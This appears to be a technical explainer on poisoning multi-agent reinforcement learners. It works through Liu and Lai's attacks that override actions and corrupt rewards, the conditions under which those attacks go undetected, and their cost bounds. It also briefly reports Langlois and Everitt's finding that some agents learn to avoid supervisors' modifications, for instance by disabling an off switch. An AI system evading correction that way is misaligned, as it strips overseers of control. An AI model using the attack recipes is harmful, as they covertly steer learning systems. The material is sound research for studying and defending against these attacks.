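However, the learner in the example correctly estimates B's reward at 0.3. The same holds for any attack that leaves the agents alone while they follow the target policy, as an attack must almost always do to keep its cost sublinear. The target policy then has the same value in both games, so the agents are mistaken only about the alternatives. An operator who compares the agents' forecasts with the rewards they receive will find that the two agree. More experience doesn't correct the error, because the agents rarely try the alternatives and the attacker interferes whenever they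 do.

An agent can also be wrong about its actions without losing any reward. In what the 2021 paper by Liu and Lai calls the exchange attack, the attacker swaps the best action and the target action whenever the agent chooses either. In the example, choosing B would now execute A and give a reward of 0.8, so the agent would settle on B and collect as much as it would have without an attacker. The attacker achieves its aim of making the agent choose B, but it has to override almost every action.

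### What it takes to keep the agents unaware

The assumption takes up only one sentence in the papers, but a real system must meet several conditions to satisfy it. Liu and Lai state one of these conditions in the multi-agent paper and leave the others implicit.

| Condition | What would break it in the robot example | Stated or implied |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing confirms which action the environment executed | A wheel sensor shows that robot 1 moved when it chose to wait | Implied |
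| No agent has an independent reading of its reward | A robot counts the cans in its own basket | Implied |
| The agents have no prior knowledge that rules out the post-attack game | The robots start out with the fact that waiting never drains the battery | Stated, as a condition for the attack to be hard to detect |
| Reports of other agents' actions match what those agents chose | Robot 2's log shows robot 1 searching, and robot 1's own log shows it waiting | Implied |

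Of these, prior knowledge may be the hardest to exclude. Liu and Lai argue that agents without a reference cannot tell a post-attack game from an ordinary one, because both are Markov games. But their attacker cannot falsify states, and agents can often infer from the states which action was taken. If a robot chooses "left" and ends up one square to the right, anyone who knows what "left" means can tell that the action was overridden. The learners in these theorems start without that knowledge, so they would learn that "left" leads to the right. People who build robots usually do have that knowledge. Assuming no prior knowledge is easier to accept for a recommendation system, where nobody knows beforehand how users will respond to an item.

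Agents can also use their own past as a reference. The detection method in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) relies on value estimates that the agent learned before the attack began. An agent whose attacker has been present since the first episode has no such estimates.

The condition on reports applies only when there are several agents. Liu and Lai write that agents "may observe the actions played by other agents", but don't specify whether these are the chosen or the executed actions. Since they assume that the agents credit outcomes to the chosen joint action, any reports must show what the agents chose. If the reports showed executed actions, robots 2 and 3 would correctly credit the reward of 0.5 to "all three search", and robot 1 could discover the override by comparing a report with its own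 log. V-learning avoids the issue because each agent uses only its own actions and rewards.

Having several agents can help or hinder the attacker. If agents know that their rewards should always match, they could compare them and notice when the attacker had changed only one agent's reward. But the presence of other learners can also make an attack harder to detect. Suppose agent 2 in the cooperate/defect game cooperates and receives 0.5. If it sees only its own actions, it cannot tell whether agent 1 chose to defect or the attacker forced agent 1 to defect. An agent expects its rewards to shift while others are still learning, so it has little reason to suspect an attack when they do.

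### Three levels of awareness

An agent can adapt to an attack without knowing about it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a mouse that chooses to go left or right on slippery ice. The mouse ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so going right yields cheese in 70% of episodes. Suppose the ice changes so that the mouse ends up on its chosen side only 25% of the time. If the change lasts for many episodes, the mouse can learn to go left. If it happens in a single episode after the mouse has finished learning, the mouse still goes right, and its chance of cheese drops to 30%.

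Kenton and colleagues would call the mouse aware of the lasting change because it can adapt to it. Liu and Lai's agents adapt in the same way, and if they didn't, an attacker couldn't teach them anything. They are unaware in the narrower sense that they don't distinguish an attacker's interference from the normal behavior of their environment.

In this narrower sense, a learner can be in one of three positions:

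- **Unaware.** The learner makes no allowance for manipulation and files every outcome under the action it chose.
- **Aware but unable to see.** The learner allows for the possibility that its actions may be overridden, but cannot tell when this happens.
- **Able to see executed actions.** After each step, the learner finds out what the environment received, and can file the outcome under that action.

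The table below applies these positions to the example with actions A and B. The aware learner is assumed to know what the attacker does when it overrides A, and that it overrides A at most three times in four, but not exactly how often. The learner also knows that the attacker never overrides B.

| Learner | Estimate of A with overrides only | Estimate of A with overrides and zeros |
|---|---|---|
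| Unaware | 0.425 | 0.2 |
| Aware but unable to see | Between 0.425 and 0.8 | Between 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Able to see executed actions | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Under the mixed attack, the unaware learner is wrongly confident that A is worse than B, which has a reward of 0.3. The aware learner has the same data but cannot tell which action is better, so it needs a principle for acting under uncertainty. The "attacker-aware victim" of McMahan and colleagues knows which manipulations are possible and picks the policy that does best against the most damaging of them. This gives it a worst-case guarantee, which is different from a guarantee of low regret.

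*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies the third position. Its focus is on human supervisors who stop an agent from doing something dangerous, and on faulty hardware, rather than on attackers. Its model, the modified-action Markov decision process, adds a function $\mathcal{P}_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ to the usual single-agent model. This function gives the probability that the environment receives action $a$ in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. Some learning algorithms end up behaving as if nobody ever modified their actions, while others learn to avoid the modifications, for instance by disabling an off switch.

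This model covers more than the attacks described so far, because it lets the modification depend on the agent's whole policy. For example, a supervisor might simulate how the agent would behave elsewhere before letting it proceed. Langlois and Everitt note that modifications can be treated as part of the environment's transitions only if they depend on no more than what the policy prescribes in the current state. Liu and Lai's overrides meet this condition, so the post-attack game exists. Kenton and colleagues later redrew the model so that the agent's decisions cannot depend on seeing the modification, which puts the agent in the second position.

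Recording outcomes under the executed action rather than the chosen one is not always better. In one environment that Langlois and Everitt tested, an agent crossing a grid can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves become random. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, was given the executed actions and learned to drink, because it attributed the poor results to the random moves rather than to the whisky. Langlois and Everitt point out that it would have learned to avoid the whisky if it had recorded the actions it chose. Drunkenness is a lasting feature of that environment, so the agent should plan around it. An agent should also plan around an attacker's overrides if the attacker will remain, but not if the goal is to learn what the actions themselves do.

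A learner that sees the executed actions still needs the environment to execute each one often enough. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning finds the true values under this condition, but they warn that an agent's usual random exploration no longer ensures that the condition holds. If the attacker replaced action A every time, the learner would never get any data on A.

The other limit is that knowing the executed action doesn't always protect the learner from corrupted rewards. In the example, the learner would record the zeros meant to discredit A under B, the action the environment executed, and A would look even better by comparison. But an attacker who realised this could stop overriding A and deliver a reward of 0 whenever the learner chose it. The learner would then know which action the environment had executed and still conclude that A was worthless.

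## Why can overriding actions alone, or corrupting rewards alone, fail?

An attacker who can only override actions, or only corrupt rewards, cannot teach agents some behaviours at a sublinear cost. Liu and Lai prove this with two small games, one of which is the cooperate/defect game from the earlier sections. The result holds even for a white-box attacker, who knows the whole game.

### What the post-attack game must look like

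An attacker facing a single learner must make the target policy earn strictly more than any other policy in the post-attack game. When there are several learners, each agent's best policy depends on what the others do, and low regret guarantees only that the agents approach some coarse correlated equilibrium. The attacker therefore has to rule out every equilibrium it does not want.

Making the target policy the only Nash equilibrium is not enough. Suppose two agents can each pass or name a number from 1 to 3. An agent that passes gets a reward of 0.4 whatever the other does. If both name the same number, agent 1 gets 1. If agent 2's number is the next one after agent 1's, with 1 following 3, agent 2 gets 1. Otherwise, an agent that names a number gets 0.

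The only Nash equilibrium is for both agents to pass. Agent 1 will name a number only if agent 2 names the same one at least 40% of the time. Agent 2 will name that number only if agent 1 names the preceding one at least 40% of the time, and so on around the circle, until agent 2 would have to name each of three numbers at least 40% of the time, which is impossible. But a mediator could pick at random among the six winning pairs of numbers, which gives each agent 0.5 on average. An agent that committed in advance to a number would win only a third of the time, and one that committed to passing would get 0.4. Following the mediator is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium in which nobody passes.

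Agents with low regret can even play only strictly dominated actions. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, show that a coarse correlated equilibrium may consist entirely of such actions. According to *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games* (2023), agents can play nothing else forever and still have negative regret. This can happen when different actions dominate different alternatives, because no single action then improves on all of them. The cooperate/defect game rules it out because one action dominates every other, and an agent can commit to that action.

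The attacker also needs a margin, because agents trained for a limited time reach only an approximate equilibrium. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), agents using a standard no-regret method in a one-step game typically need a number of rounds proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$ for their average play to be an $\epsilon$-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds.

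Liu and Lai combine these requirements. Let $\tilde{G}_s(\pi)$ be the most that any agent could gain in the post-attack game by abandoning the joint policy $\pi$ on its own, when an episode starts in state $s$:

$$\tilde{G}_s(\pi) = \max_i \left[\max_{\pi'_i} \tilde{V}_{i,1}^{\pi'_i \times \pi_{-i}}(s) - \tilde{V}_{i,1}^{\pi}(s)\right].$$

The attack must then achieve the following for every starting state:

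- $\tilde{G}_s(\pi^\dagger) = 0$, so the target policy is an equilibrium.
- $\tilde{G}_s(\pi) > 0$ for every other product policy, so there is no other Nash equilibrium.
- $\tilde{G}_s(\pi) > \epsilon$ for every joint policy, correlated or not, that never plays the target joint action in any state. No such policy is even an $\epsilon$-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium.

A simple way to meet all three conditions is to make each agent's target action strictly dominant by a large enough margin. In *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing*, Ma, Wu and Zhu (2021) aim for strict dominance in one-step games whose payoffs an outsider can change.

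### Why the attacker must leave compliant agents alone

A successful attack makes the agents follow the target policy almost all the time. So, as with bandits, if the attacker interferes by a fixed amount each time they follow it, the total interference grows linearly over time, however small each change is.

An attacker who interferes only when some agent departs from the target policy interferes much less in the long run. At each such step, the overrides and reward changes add up to at most $2m$, since the attacker can override each of the $m$ agents once and change each agent's reward by at most 1. If the number of departures grows sublinearly, so does the total interference.

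An efficient attacker with a fixed rule therefore cannot make the target policy look better than it is, so it has to make the alternatives look worse. Overriding actions alone, or corrupting rewards alone, can make them look worse only by a limited amount.

### Overrides cannot go below the worst outcome

In the cooperate/defect game, each agent gets 1 if both cooperate, 0.5 if only one does, and 0.1 if both defect. Suppose the attacker wants both to defect and can only override actions. An override replaces one joint action with another, so the average reward after any choice is a mixture of 1, 0.5 and 0.1. It can never fall below 0.1, which is what each agent gets when both defect as the attacker wants.

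Let $r_{CC}$, $r_{CD}$, $r_{DC}$ and $r_{DD}$ be the mean rewards in the post-attack game, with agent 1's choice first. Both agents always receive the same reward, so each pair of choices needs only one number. If the attacker does not interfere when both agents defect, $r_{DD} = 0.1$. Joint defection is then an equilibrium only if neither agent gains by switching to cooperation, so $r_{CD}$ and $r_{DC}$ must also be exactly 0.1. The attacker can arrange this by making both agents defect whenever only one of them chose to.

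If $r_{CC}$ is above 0.1, joint cooperation is also an equilibrium, since an agent that switched to defection would see its reward drop to 0.1. If $r_{CC}$ is 0.1, all four cells give the same reward and every joint policy is an equilibrium. Some learners might still drift towards defection by accident, but their guarantees don't ensure it.

The attacker could try to reward compliance by sometimes replacing joint defection with something better. To see what this costs, start with joint cooperation, which must not be an $\epsilon$-approximate equilibrium. Some agent must gain more than $\epsilon$ by defecting alone. If it is agent 1, then

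$$r_{DC} > r_{CC} + \epsilon \ge 0.1 + \epsilon.$$

Agent 1 defecting while agent 2 cooperates must not be an approximate equilibrium either. Agent 1 would lose by going back to cooperation, so agent 2 has to gain by defecting as well:

$$r_{DD} > r_{DC} + \epsilon > 0.1 + 2\epsilon.$$

Liu and Lai use the looser bound $0.1 + \epsilon$, which is enough for their theorem. Making both agents cooperate instead of defect takes two overrides and adds 0.9 to the reward, or 0.45 per override. Changing only one agent's action adds 0.4, so each override adds at most 0.45. Raising the compliant reward by $2\epsilon$ therefore takes at least $2\epsilon/0.45$ overrides per step. With a margin of $\epsilon = 0.05$, that is more than 220,000 overrides in a million steps, and the number grows in proportion to the number of steps. This gives their Theorem 1, which states that for some games and target policies,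 no fixed rule that only overrides actions is both successful and efficient.

The attack fails because the target is the worst outcome in the game for both agents. Bandit attackers who swap arms face the same obstacle when they want the learner to choose the worst arm.

### Corrupted rewards cannot cancel a better future

An attacker who corrupts rewards could succeed in this game by delivering 0 to any agent that cooperates and 0.1 to any agent that defects. Defecting would then be better by 0.1 whatever the other agent did, and the attacker would not change the rewards for joint defection. Ma and colleagues prove that changing payoffs can install any target in any one-step game at sublinear cost. A game in which reward corruption fails therefore needs at least two steps.

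Liu and Lai construct one with two agents, two steps and three states. Every episode starts in $s_1$ and moves to $s_2$ or $s_3$ for the second step. Both agents always receive the same mean reward:

| State | Both cooperate | Only one cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| $s_2$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| $s_3$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If both agents defect in $s_1$, they move to $s_2$ with probability 0.9 and to $s_3$ with probability 0.1. After any other joint action, the probabilities are reversed. The attacker again wants both agents to defect everywhere. Compliant agents usually end up in $s_2$, where the reward for defecting is 0.1, but if either agent cooperates in $s_1$, they usually move to $s_3$, where the reward for defecting is 0.9.

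The most that the attacker can do to an agent that cooperates in $s_1$ is to deliver a reward of 0 for that step. It cannot stop the agent from reaching the better state. If the attacker leaves compliant steps alone, the agent's choices compare as follows:

| First step | First reward | Expected second reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect, as the attacker wants | 0.2 | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.38 |
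| Cooperate while the other agent defects, then defect | 0 | 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 | 0.82 |

The agent is better off cooperating, even though the attacker has taken away the whole reward for it.

Now suppose that the attacker also changes the rewards for compliance. Let $x$, $y$ and $z$ be the mean rewards that an agent receives for joint defection in $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$. The target policy can be an equilibrium only if

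$$x + 0.9y + 0.1z \ge 0 + 0.1y + 0.9z, \quad \text{or} \quad x \ge 0.8(z - y).$$

In their proof, Liu and Lai limit the change in each second-step reward to 0.1, because larger changes would already require a fixed amount of corruption per episode. Then $z$ is at least 0.8 and $y$ at most 0.2, so $x$ must be at least 0.48. The true reward is 0.2, so the attacker has to add at least 0.28 per agent in every compliant episode. If it left the second-step rewards unchanged, it would have to add 0.44.

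The attacker needs less corruption than these figures suggest. Compliant agents reach $s_3$ in only a tenth of episodes, so a change to the reward there rarely applies. Cutting that reward from 0.9 to 0.35 makes both choices worth 0.325, and cutting it slightly further makes defecting better. A change of 0.55 in a tenth of episodes averages 0.055 per agent per episode, or 0.11 for both agents. No fixed rule with a smaller average change satisfies the inequality, because every other change does less to satisfy it per unit of corruption. Total corruption still grows linearly with the number of episodes, so the conclusion of Theorem 2 stands: with rewards between 0 and 1, there are games and target policies for which no fixed rule that only corrupts rewards is both successful and efficient.

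Over ten million episodes, this attack's total cost would be about 1.1 million, which an attacker with a large budget and a limited horizon might accept. The theorem describes how the cost grows, and does not show that reward corruption could never produce the target behaviour.

An attacker who can only override actions also fails in this three-state game, because $s_2$ has the same rewards as the cooperate/defect game. Liu and Lai simulated the game for ten million episodes with agents running V-learning, the decentralised algorithm described earlier. They tried one attack that only overrides actions, one that only corrupts rewards, and a mixed attack that does both. Cost and loss grew linearly under the first two attacks and sublinearly under the mixed attack. These results are consistent with the theorems, but the simulation tested only one attack of each kind, so only the proofs cover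 all other fixed rules.

### An earlier theorem about a single agent

Rangi and colleagues found in 2022 that overriding actions alone, or corrupting rewards alone, can fail against a single learner. Their example has two states, two actions and two steps per episode. "Stay" keeps the agent where it is and gives a reward of 0.25 in the first state and 0.6 in the second. "Switch" moves the agent to the other state and gives a reward of 1 in either state. The attacker wants the agent always to stay, which gives a total reward of 0.5 if an episode starts in the first state.

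The agent could instead switch and then stay. An attacker who corrupts rewards can cut the reward for switching to 0, but the agent still gets 0.6 in the second state. An attacker who overrides actions can turn "switch" into "stay". The agent then gets 0.25 twice, and the total of 0.5 only ties with the target policy. Rangi and colleagues require the target policy to be strictly better, so a tie counts as a failure.

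Under their theorem, the attacker may not change any step at which the agent takes the target action. Liu and Lai allow such changes and show that the attack cost grows linearly. The restriction matters for the reward half of the example because the 0.6 comes from staying, so the attacker may not change it. But if every episode starts in the first state, an agent that follows the target policy never reaches the second. Without the restriction, the attacker could cut the 0.6 to 0.4 at the second step and deliver 0 for switching. Departing from the target policy would then earn at most 0.4, and the attacker would need to intervene only when the agent departed.

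The example therefore shows an obstacle to attacking with little reward corruption only if a steady share of episodes starts in the second state. In those episodes, a compliant agent would collect the reduced reward, so the attacker would have to corrupt the reward each time. Liu and Lai's game does not need this assumption, because its random transitions keep bringing compliant agents to $s_3$.

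Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues later devised a test for when reward corruption works against a single agent. It finds the largest margin by which an attacker can make the target policy look best. For the two-state example, they report a margin of −0.1, which is 0.5 minus 0.6. Their test protects the rewards for compliance only in states that the target policy visits, so this figure also assumes that some episodes start in the second state.

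Another early paper, *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020), considers an attacker who can change any single reward by at most $\Delta$. The agent runs Q-learning and discounts future rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step. Its Q-values stay within $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ of the true ones, however much the attacker changes rewards in total. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\Delta = 0.01$, no Q-value is off by more than 0.1, so the agent still finds the best action in each state if that action's true Q-value is more than 0.2 above the next best.

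### Where the theorems stop

Liu and Lai prove that games of this kind exist, but do not show how common such games are. Their theorems depend on several restrictions on the attacker.

Corrupting rewards alone can fail partly because the rewards an attacker can deliver are limited. In the three-state game, an attacker who could deliver a reward of −0.5 for cooperating in $s_1$ would reduce the total for that choice from 0.82 to 0.32. Defecting earns 0.38, so it would become the better choice, and the attacker would not need to interfere with compliant agents.

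The theorems also cover only Markov attack strategies, whose interventions depend on the current state, step and actions. An attacker with a memory could deliver a reward of 0 at the second step whenever an agent had cooperated at the first. Cooperating in $s_1$ would then earn nothing in total, and the attacker would not need to apply this punishment while the agents complied. But the reward in $s_3$ would depend on how the agents got there, so they would no longer face a Markov game with these three states, and a guarantee that holds only for Markov games would not cover their behaviour.

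The theorems also do not cover rules that change over time. Ma and colleagues use such a rule when the target gives some player the worst possible payoff, so the designer cannot make the alternatives look worse. The designer instead improves the target payoff by a small amount that shrinks over the rounds. It shrinks slowly enough that the players still learn to prefer the target, but fast enough that the total cost grows more slowly than the number of rounds. In one simulation of rock-paper-scissors, the target was for one player to choose rock and the other paper, so that the first player would always lose. The players chose this pair in 34% of rounds when the game lasted 10,000 rounds and in 88% when it lasted ten million. The average cost per round fell from 1.7 to 0.40.

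The same idea gets around Theorem 1 in the cooperate/defect game. In round $t$, let $w_t = t^{-1/4}$. When both agents defect, the attacker makes both cooperate with probability $w_t$. When only one defects, it makes both cooperate with probability $w_t/2$ and otherwise makes both defect. When both cooperate, it always makes both defect. The mean rewards in these three cases are $0.1 + 0.9w_t$, $0.1 + 0.45w_t$ and $0.1$, so each agent gains $0.45w_t$ by defecting, whatever the other does.

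Some algorithms for one-step games guarantee that regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$ even when rewards change over time. Agents with this guarantee cooperate on the order of $T^{3/4}$ times. The attacker overrides compliant agents at most about $\frac{8}{3}T^{3/4}$ times, which is 84,000 overrides in a million rounds and 2.7 billion in a trillion. Both counts grow more slowly than $T$, so the attack is successful and efficient even though it uses only overrides. Theorem 1 does not rule this out, because it assumes a fixed rule and a fixed margin $\epsilon$.

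Overrides fail in the cooperate/defect game because of a tie, which any small advantage can break. In the three-state game, cooperating at the first step leads by 0.44, so a shrinking improvement would not make reward corruption work. An attacker without a memory has to keep corrupting rewards to close that gap.

Both failures also depend on the target policy. In the same three-state game, if the attacker wants the agents to cooperate in $s_1$ and $s_2$ and defect only in $s_3$, either overriding actions or corrupting rewards is enough by itself.

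## When is one of the two powers enough?

An attacker can succeed with overrides alone, or with reward corruption alone, if that power can make every deviation from the target policy look worse than following it. Liu and Lai give a sufficient condition for each power and an attack that works when the condition holds. They test both attacks on the three-state game from the previous section, with a target policy under which the two agents cooperate in $s_1$ and $s_2$ and defect in $s_3$.

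This target is easy because it is already a Nash equilibrium of the real game. An agent that deviates alone gets 0.5 instead of 1 in the first two states, and 0.5 instead of 0.9 in $s_3$. The attacker mainly has to prevent joint cooperation in $s_3$, which the agents might still settle on because it is also an equilibrium and gives a reward of 1.

### Overriding actions alone

Condition 1 requires that in every state $s$ and at every step $h$, some joint action $\mathbf{a}$ is worse than the target for every agent $i$:

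$$V_{i,h}^{\pi^\dagger}(s) > Q_{i,h}^{\pi^\dagger}(s, \mathbf{a}).$$

Both sides assume that the agents follow the target policy from the next step on. If several joint actions qualify, the attacker compares how much each one harms the agent it harms least, and picks the action for which that harm is greatest. The chosen action is called the punishing action, $\pi^-_h(s)$.

Liu and Lai's d-portion attack leaves the agents alone when all of them choose their target actions. Otherwise it overrides the joint action with either the target or the punishing action. If $n$ of the $m$ agents complied, the environment receives the target with probability

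$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{n}{2m}$$

and the punishing action the rest of the time. With two agents, the environment receives the target three times in four if one agent departs, and half the time if both do.

In $s_3$, the punishing action is for one agent to cooperate and the other to defect, which pays 0.5 each. The attack changes the mean rewards there as follows:

| Agents choosing to defect | Target executed | Real reward | Reward under attack |
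|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Always | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| One | 3 times in 4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Neither | Half the time | 1 | 0.7 |

Each agent now gains 0.1 by defecting, whatever the other does. Joint cooperation used to be the best outcome in this state and has become the worst.

The attacker has to grade the probabilities this way because there are several agents. Suppose it executed the punishing action after every departure. If both agents cooperated in $s_3$, each would get 0.5, and an agent that switched back to defecting alone would still get 0.5. Joint cooperation would therefore remain an equilibrium. Under the d-portion attack, each agent that complies raises the chance of the target by $1/(2m)$, so an agent does better by complying even when all the others depart.

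The proof works backwards from the last step, where only the immediate reward matters. The target action is strictly dominant for each agent there, by 0.225 in $s_2$ and by 0.1 in $s_3$. Any equilibrium must therefore follow the target at the last step, which fixes each state's value for the step before. In $s_1$, the target is worth 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.91 over the episode, and the punishing action, joint defection, is worth 1.19. The agents get 1.91 if both comply, 1.73 if one does and 1.55 if neither does, so complying is dominant here too. In a longer game, the same argument continues back to the first step.

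For the target policy to be the only equilibrium, it must also be able to reach every state at every step. If play never reaches a state, the agents could deviate from the target there and still be in equilibrium. The attack cannot make a state unreachable, because it executes the target policy at least half the time.

### What the override attack costs

Let $\Delta_{i,h}(s)$ be the amount by which the punishing action is worse than the target for agent $i$, and $\Delta_{\min}$ the smallest such gap. If each agent's regret is at most $\mathcal{R}(T)$, Liu and Lai's bounds are

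$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Loss1}] \le \frac{2m^2\,\mathcal{R}(T)}{\Delta_{\min}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Cost}] \le \frac{2m^3\,\mathcal{R}(T)}{\Delta_{\min}}.$$

A one-step game shows where these bounds come from. Each departure lowers an agent's reward by at least $\Delta_{\min}/(2m)$, so a limit on the agent's regret also limits how often it departs. With two agents ($m = 2$), a gap $\Delta_{\min}$ of 0.4 and a regret of 1,000 per agent, each agent departs at most 10,000 times, for a total of at most 20,000. Each departure may lead the attacker to override both agents, so the attacker makes at most 40,000 overrides.

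Longer games need an extra condition. At every step, the smallest gap must be at least as large as the largest gaps at all later steps put together:

$$\min_{s,i} \Delta_{i,h}(s) \ge \sum_{h'=h+1}^{H} \max_{s,i} \Delta_{i,h'}(s).$$

The reason is that regret is measured with the other agents' behaviour held fixed. If the others will depart later in the episode, complying now may lead to a state where their departures do more damage. The condition ensures this later damage cannot cancel the benefit of complying now.

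This restriction is severe because it makes the gaps grow quickly towards the start of an episode. In a ten-step episode, the largest gap at the first step must be at least 256 times the largest at the last. No gap can exceed 10, so the gaps at the last step are at most about 0.04. The bounds divide by the smallest gap, so they are loose for long episodes even where they apply. They may also need another factor of $m$ in longer games, because the proof seems to treat the agents' combined regret as the regret of one agent. Neither problem affects how the bounds grow with time.

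The three-state game fails the extra condition, since the gap is 0.72 in $s_1$ and 0.9 in $s_2$. The attack still worked when Liu and Lai ran it there against agents using V-learning, with cost and loss growing sublinearly. In their plots, both totals stay below 12,000 over a million episodes, in which the two agents make four million choices.

Condition 1 is stricter than necessary. It can never hold for two agents with exactly opposed rewards, because any outcome that is worse for one is better for the other, but overrides alone can still work in such games. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an attacker might want both players to choose rock, where a win is worth 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0. If only one player chooses something else, the attacker can make that player choose rock and the other choose paper, so the player who didn't choose rock originally loses. If both choose something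 else, the attacker can make both choose rock, which is a tie. Each player therefore gets 0.5 more by choosing rock, whatever the opponent does, and the attacker doesn't have to override anyone when both choose rock.

### Finding the punishing action without knowing the game

The d-portion attack requires knowledge of the game, because the attacker has to work out which joint action is worst. Liu and Lai showed in 2021 that, against a single learner, a gray-box attacker can work out the worst action while attacking.

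With one learner, Condition 1 requires only that the target not be the worst action in any state. An attacker who knows the game can replace every departure from the target with the worst action, and needs no grading because no second agent can depart and produce a tie. The attack cost is then at most $\mathcal{R}(T)/\Delta_{\min}$, with no extra condition on the gaps.

The attacker who doesn't know the game uses the LCB-H attack, named after the lower confidence bound. For each state, step and action, it estimates the total reward the agent would get by taking that action and then following the target policy. It then subtracts a margin, which shrinks as it gathers data on that action, to get a lower bound. When the agent departs from the target policy, the attacker usually executes the target action, but with probability $1/H$ it executes the non-target action with the lowest bound. That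 action is either bad or has rarely been tried, so the attacker learns about the alternatives while it punishes the agent.

The estimates are difficult because few episodes follow the target policy to the end. If any later step executes a different action, the attacker keeps only the immediate reward and counts all later rewards as zero. To compensate, it gives more weight to episodes in which it replaced a departure with the target action. The attacker punishes only one departure in $H$, which keeps these weights to at most $(10/9)^9$, or about 2.6, in a ten-step episode. If it punished half of all departures, the weights could reach 512, and a few heavily weighted episodes would dominate the estimates.

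The agent faces a changing environment because the attacker keeps revising its estimate of which action is worst. The general theorem for LCB-H therefore assumes that the learner has low regret even when the environment changes between episodes. Liu and Lai avoid this assumption for UCB-H, a form of Q-learning that adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions it has rarely tried. They prove that, with high probability, both cost and loss grow only logarithmically with the number of steps.

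The constant in this result is very large. For $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, the main term contains the factor $H^{10}SA$ and is divided by the square of the smallest gap. Liu and Lai's simulation has ten states, five actions and ten steps per episode, which makes the factor 500 billion. The simulation lasts only 10 billion steps, so the theorem guarantees little about it unless the hidden constant is tiny.

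The attack did much better than that in simulation. The agent moved around a ring of ten positions, up to two places in either direction. Each move worked with probability between 0.5 and 1, and otherwise the agent landed at random on one of the five nearest positions, including its own. The target policy was random, except that it never used the worst action. Liu and Lai attacked UCB-H and two other learners for a billion episodes each. Cost and loss grew logarithmically against all three. LCB-H nearly matched an attacker who knew the game and punished equally often.

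### Corrupting rewards alone

Condition 2 limits how much an agent could gain in the future by departing now. Let $\Delta_R$ be the difference between the highest and lowest mean rewards anywhere in the game. For some $\eta > 0$, the target must pay every agent, in every state and at every step,

$$R_{i,h}(s, \pi^\dagger_h(s)) \ge \eta + (H-h)\Delta_R.$$

There are $H - h$ steps left after step $h$, and the agent can gain at most $\Delta_R$ at each of them by being in a better state. The right-hand side is therefore a penalty that exceeds any possible future gain by at least $\eta$.

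Liu and Lai's η-gap attack imposes exactly this penalty. It changes nothing when all agents comply. If any agent departs, each agent $i$ receives

$$\tilde{r}_{i,h} = R_{i,h}(s, \pi^\dagger_h(s)) - \left(\eta + (H-h)\Delta_R\right)\mathbb{1}\left(a_i \ne \pi^\dagger_{i,h}(s)\right).$$

An agent that complied gets what the target would have paid, even though another agent departed. One that departed gets the same amount minus the penalty. Each agent's immediate reward thus depends on the state and its own compliance, and no longer on what the others chose. Each departure costs an agent at least $\eta$ over the episode, so

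$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Loss1}] \le \frac{m\,\mathcal{R}(T)}{\eta}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Cost}] \le \frac{m^2\,\mathcal{R}(T)}{\eta}.$$

Unlike the override attack, this one needs no condition on how the gaps compare between steps.

In the three-state game, rewards range from 0.1 to 1, so $\Delta_R$ is 0.9. At the first step, one step remains and the target's reward in $s_1$ is 1, so the condition is $1 \ge \eta + 0.9$, and $\eta$ can be at most 0.1. At the second step, no steps remain, so $\eta$ only has to be at most 0.9. Taken literally, the condition covers every state at every step, and $s_3$ would fail it at the first step because its reward of 0.9 leaves no room for a positive $\eta$. The condition holds here only because every episode starts in $s_1$.

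With $\eta = 0.1$, an agent that defects in $s_1$ receives 0. An agent that cooperates in $s_3$ receives 0.8, which is 0.1 less than it would get by defecting.

The penalty in $s_1$ is far larger than necessary. An agent that complies at the second step gets 1 in $s_2$ and 0.9 in $s_3$. The first joint action changes the chance of reaching $s_2$ by at most 0.8, so departing can raise the agent's future reward by at most 0.08. Condition 2 allows for a gain of 0.9 because it uses the full range of rewards instead of the most the agent could gain. If the attacker gave 0 to every agent that departed and still gave compliant agents the target reward, complying would be better than departing by at least 0.9 in every state. An agent with a regret of 1,000 could then depart about 1,100 times, compared with 10,000 when $\eta$ is 0.1.

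The condition can also fail in games where reward corruption is easy. Suppose the agents play the cooperate/defect game twice in each episode, and the attacker wants them to defect. The target's reward is 0.1, far below the 0.9 plus $\eta$ that the condition requires. But the agents' choices in the first round don't affect the second, so the attacker has no future gain to cancel. The attack on the one-round game, which gives a reward of 0 for cooperating, therefore works in both rounds.

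Longer episodes make Condition 2 very hard to meet. In a ten-step episode, the target policy must earn more than $9\Delta_R$ at the first step. No reward exceeds 1, so all the mean rewards in the game must lie within about 0.11 of each other. Liu and Lai's can-collecting robots play six steps, with mean rewards as low as 0.2 and as high as 0.65 when two robots search together. The target policy would have to earn at least 2.25 at the first step, so no target policy qualifies. Liu and Lai acknowledge that both of their conditions "may be strict" and may not hold in practice.

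### Rewards without a floor

Condition 2 keeps the η-gap formula from producing a negative reward. If the attacker may deliver rewards of any size, it can use the same formula for any game and any target policy. The proof that complying is dominant doesn't change, but the agents' regret guarantees must cover the wider range of rewards.

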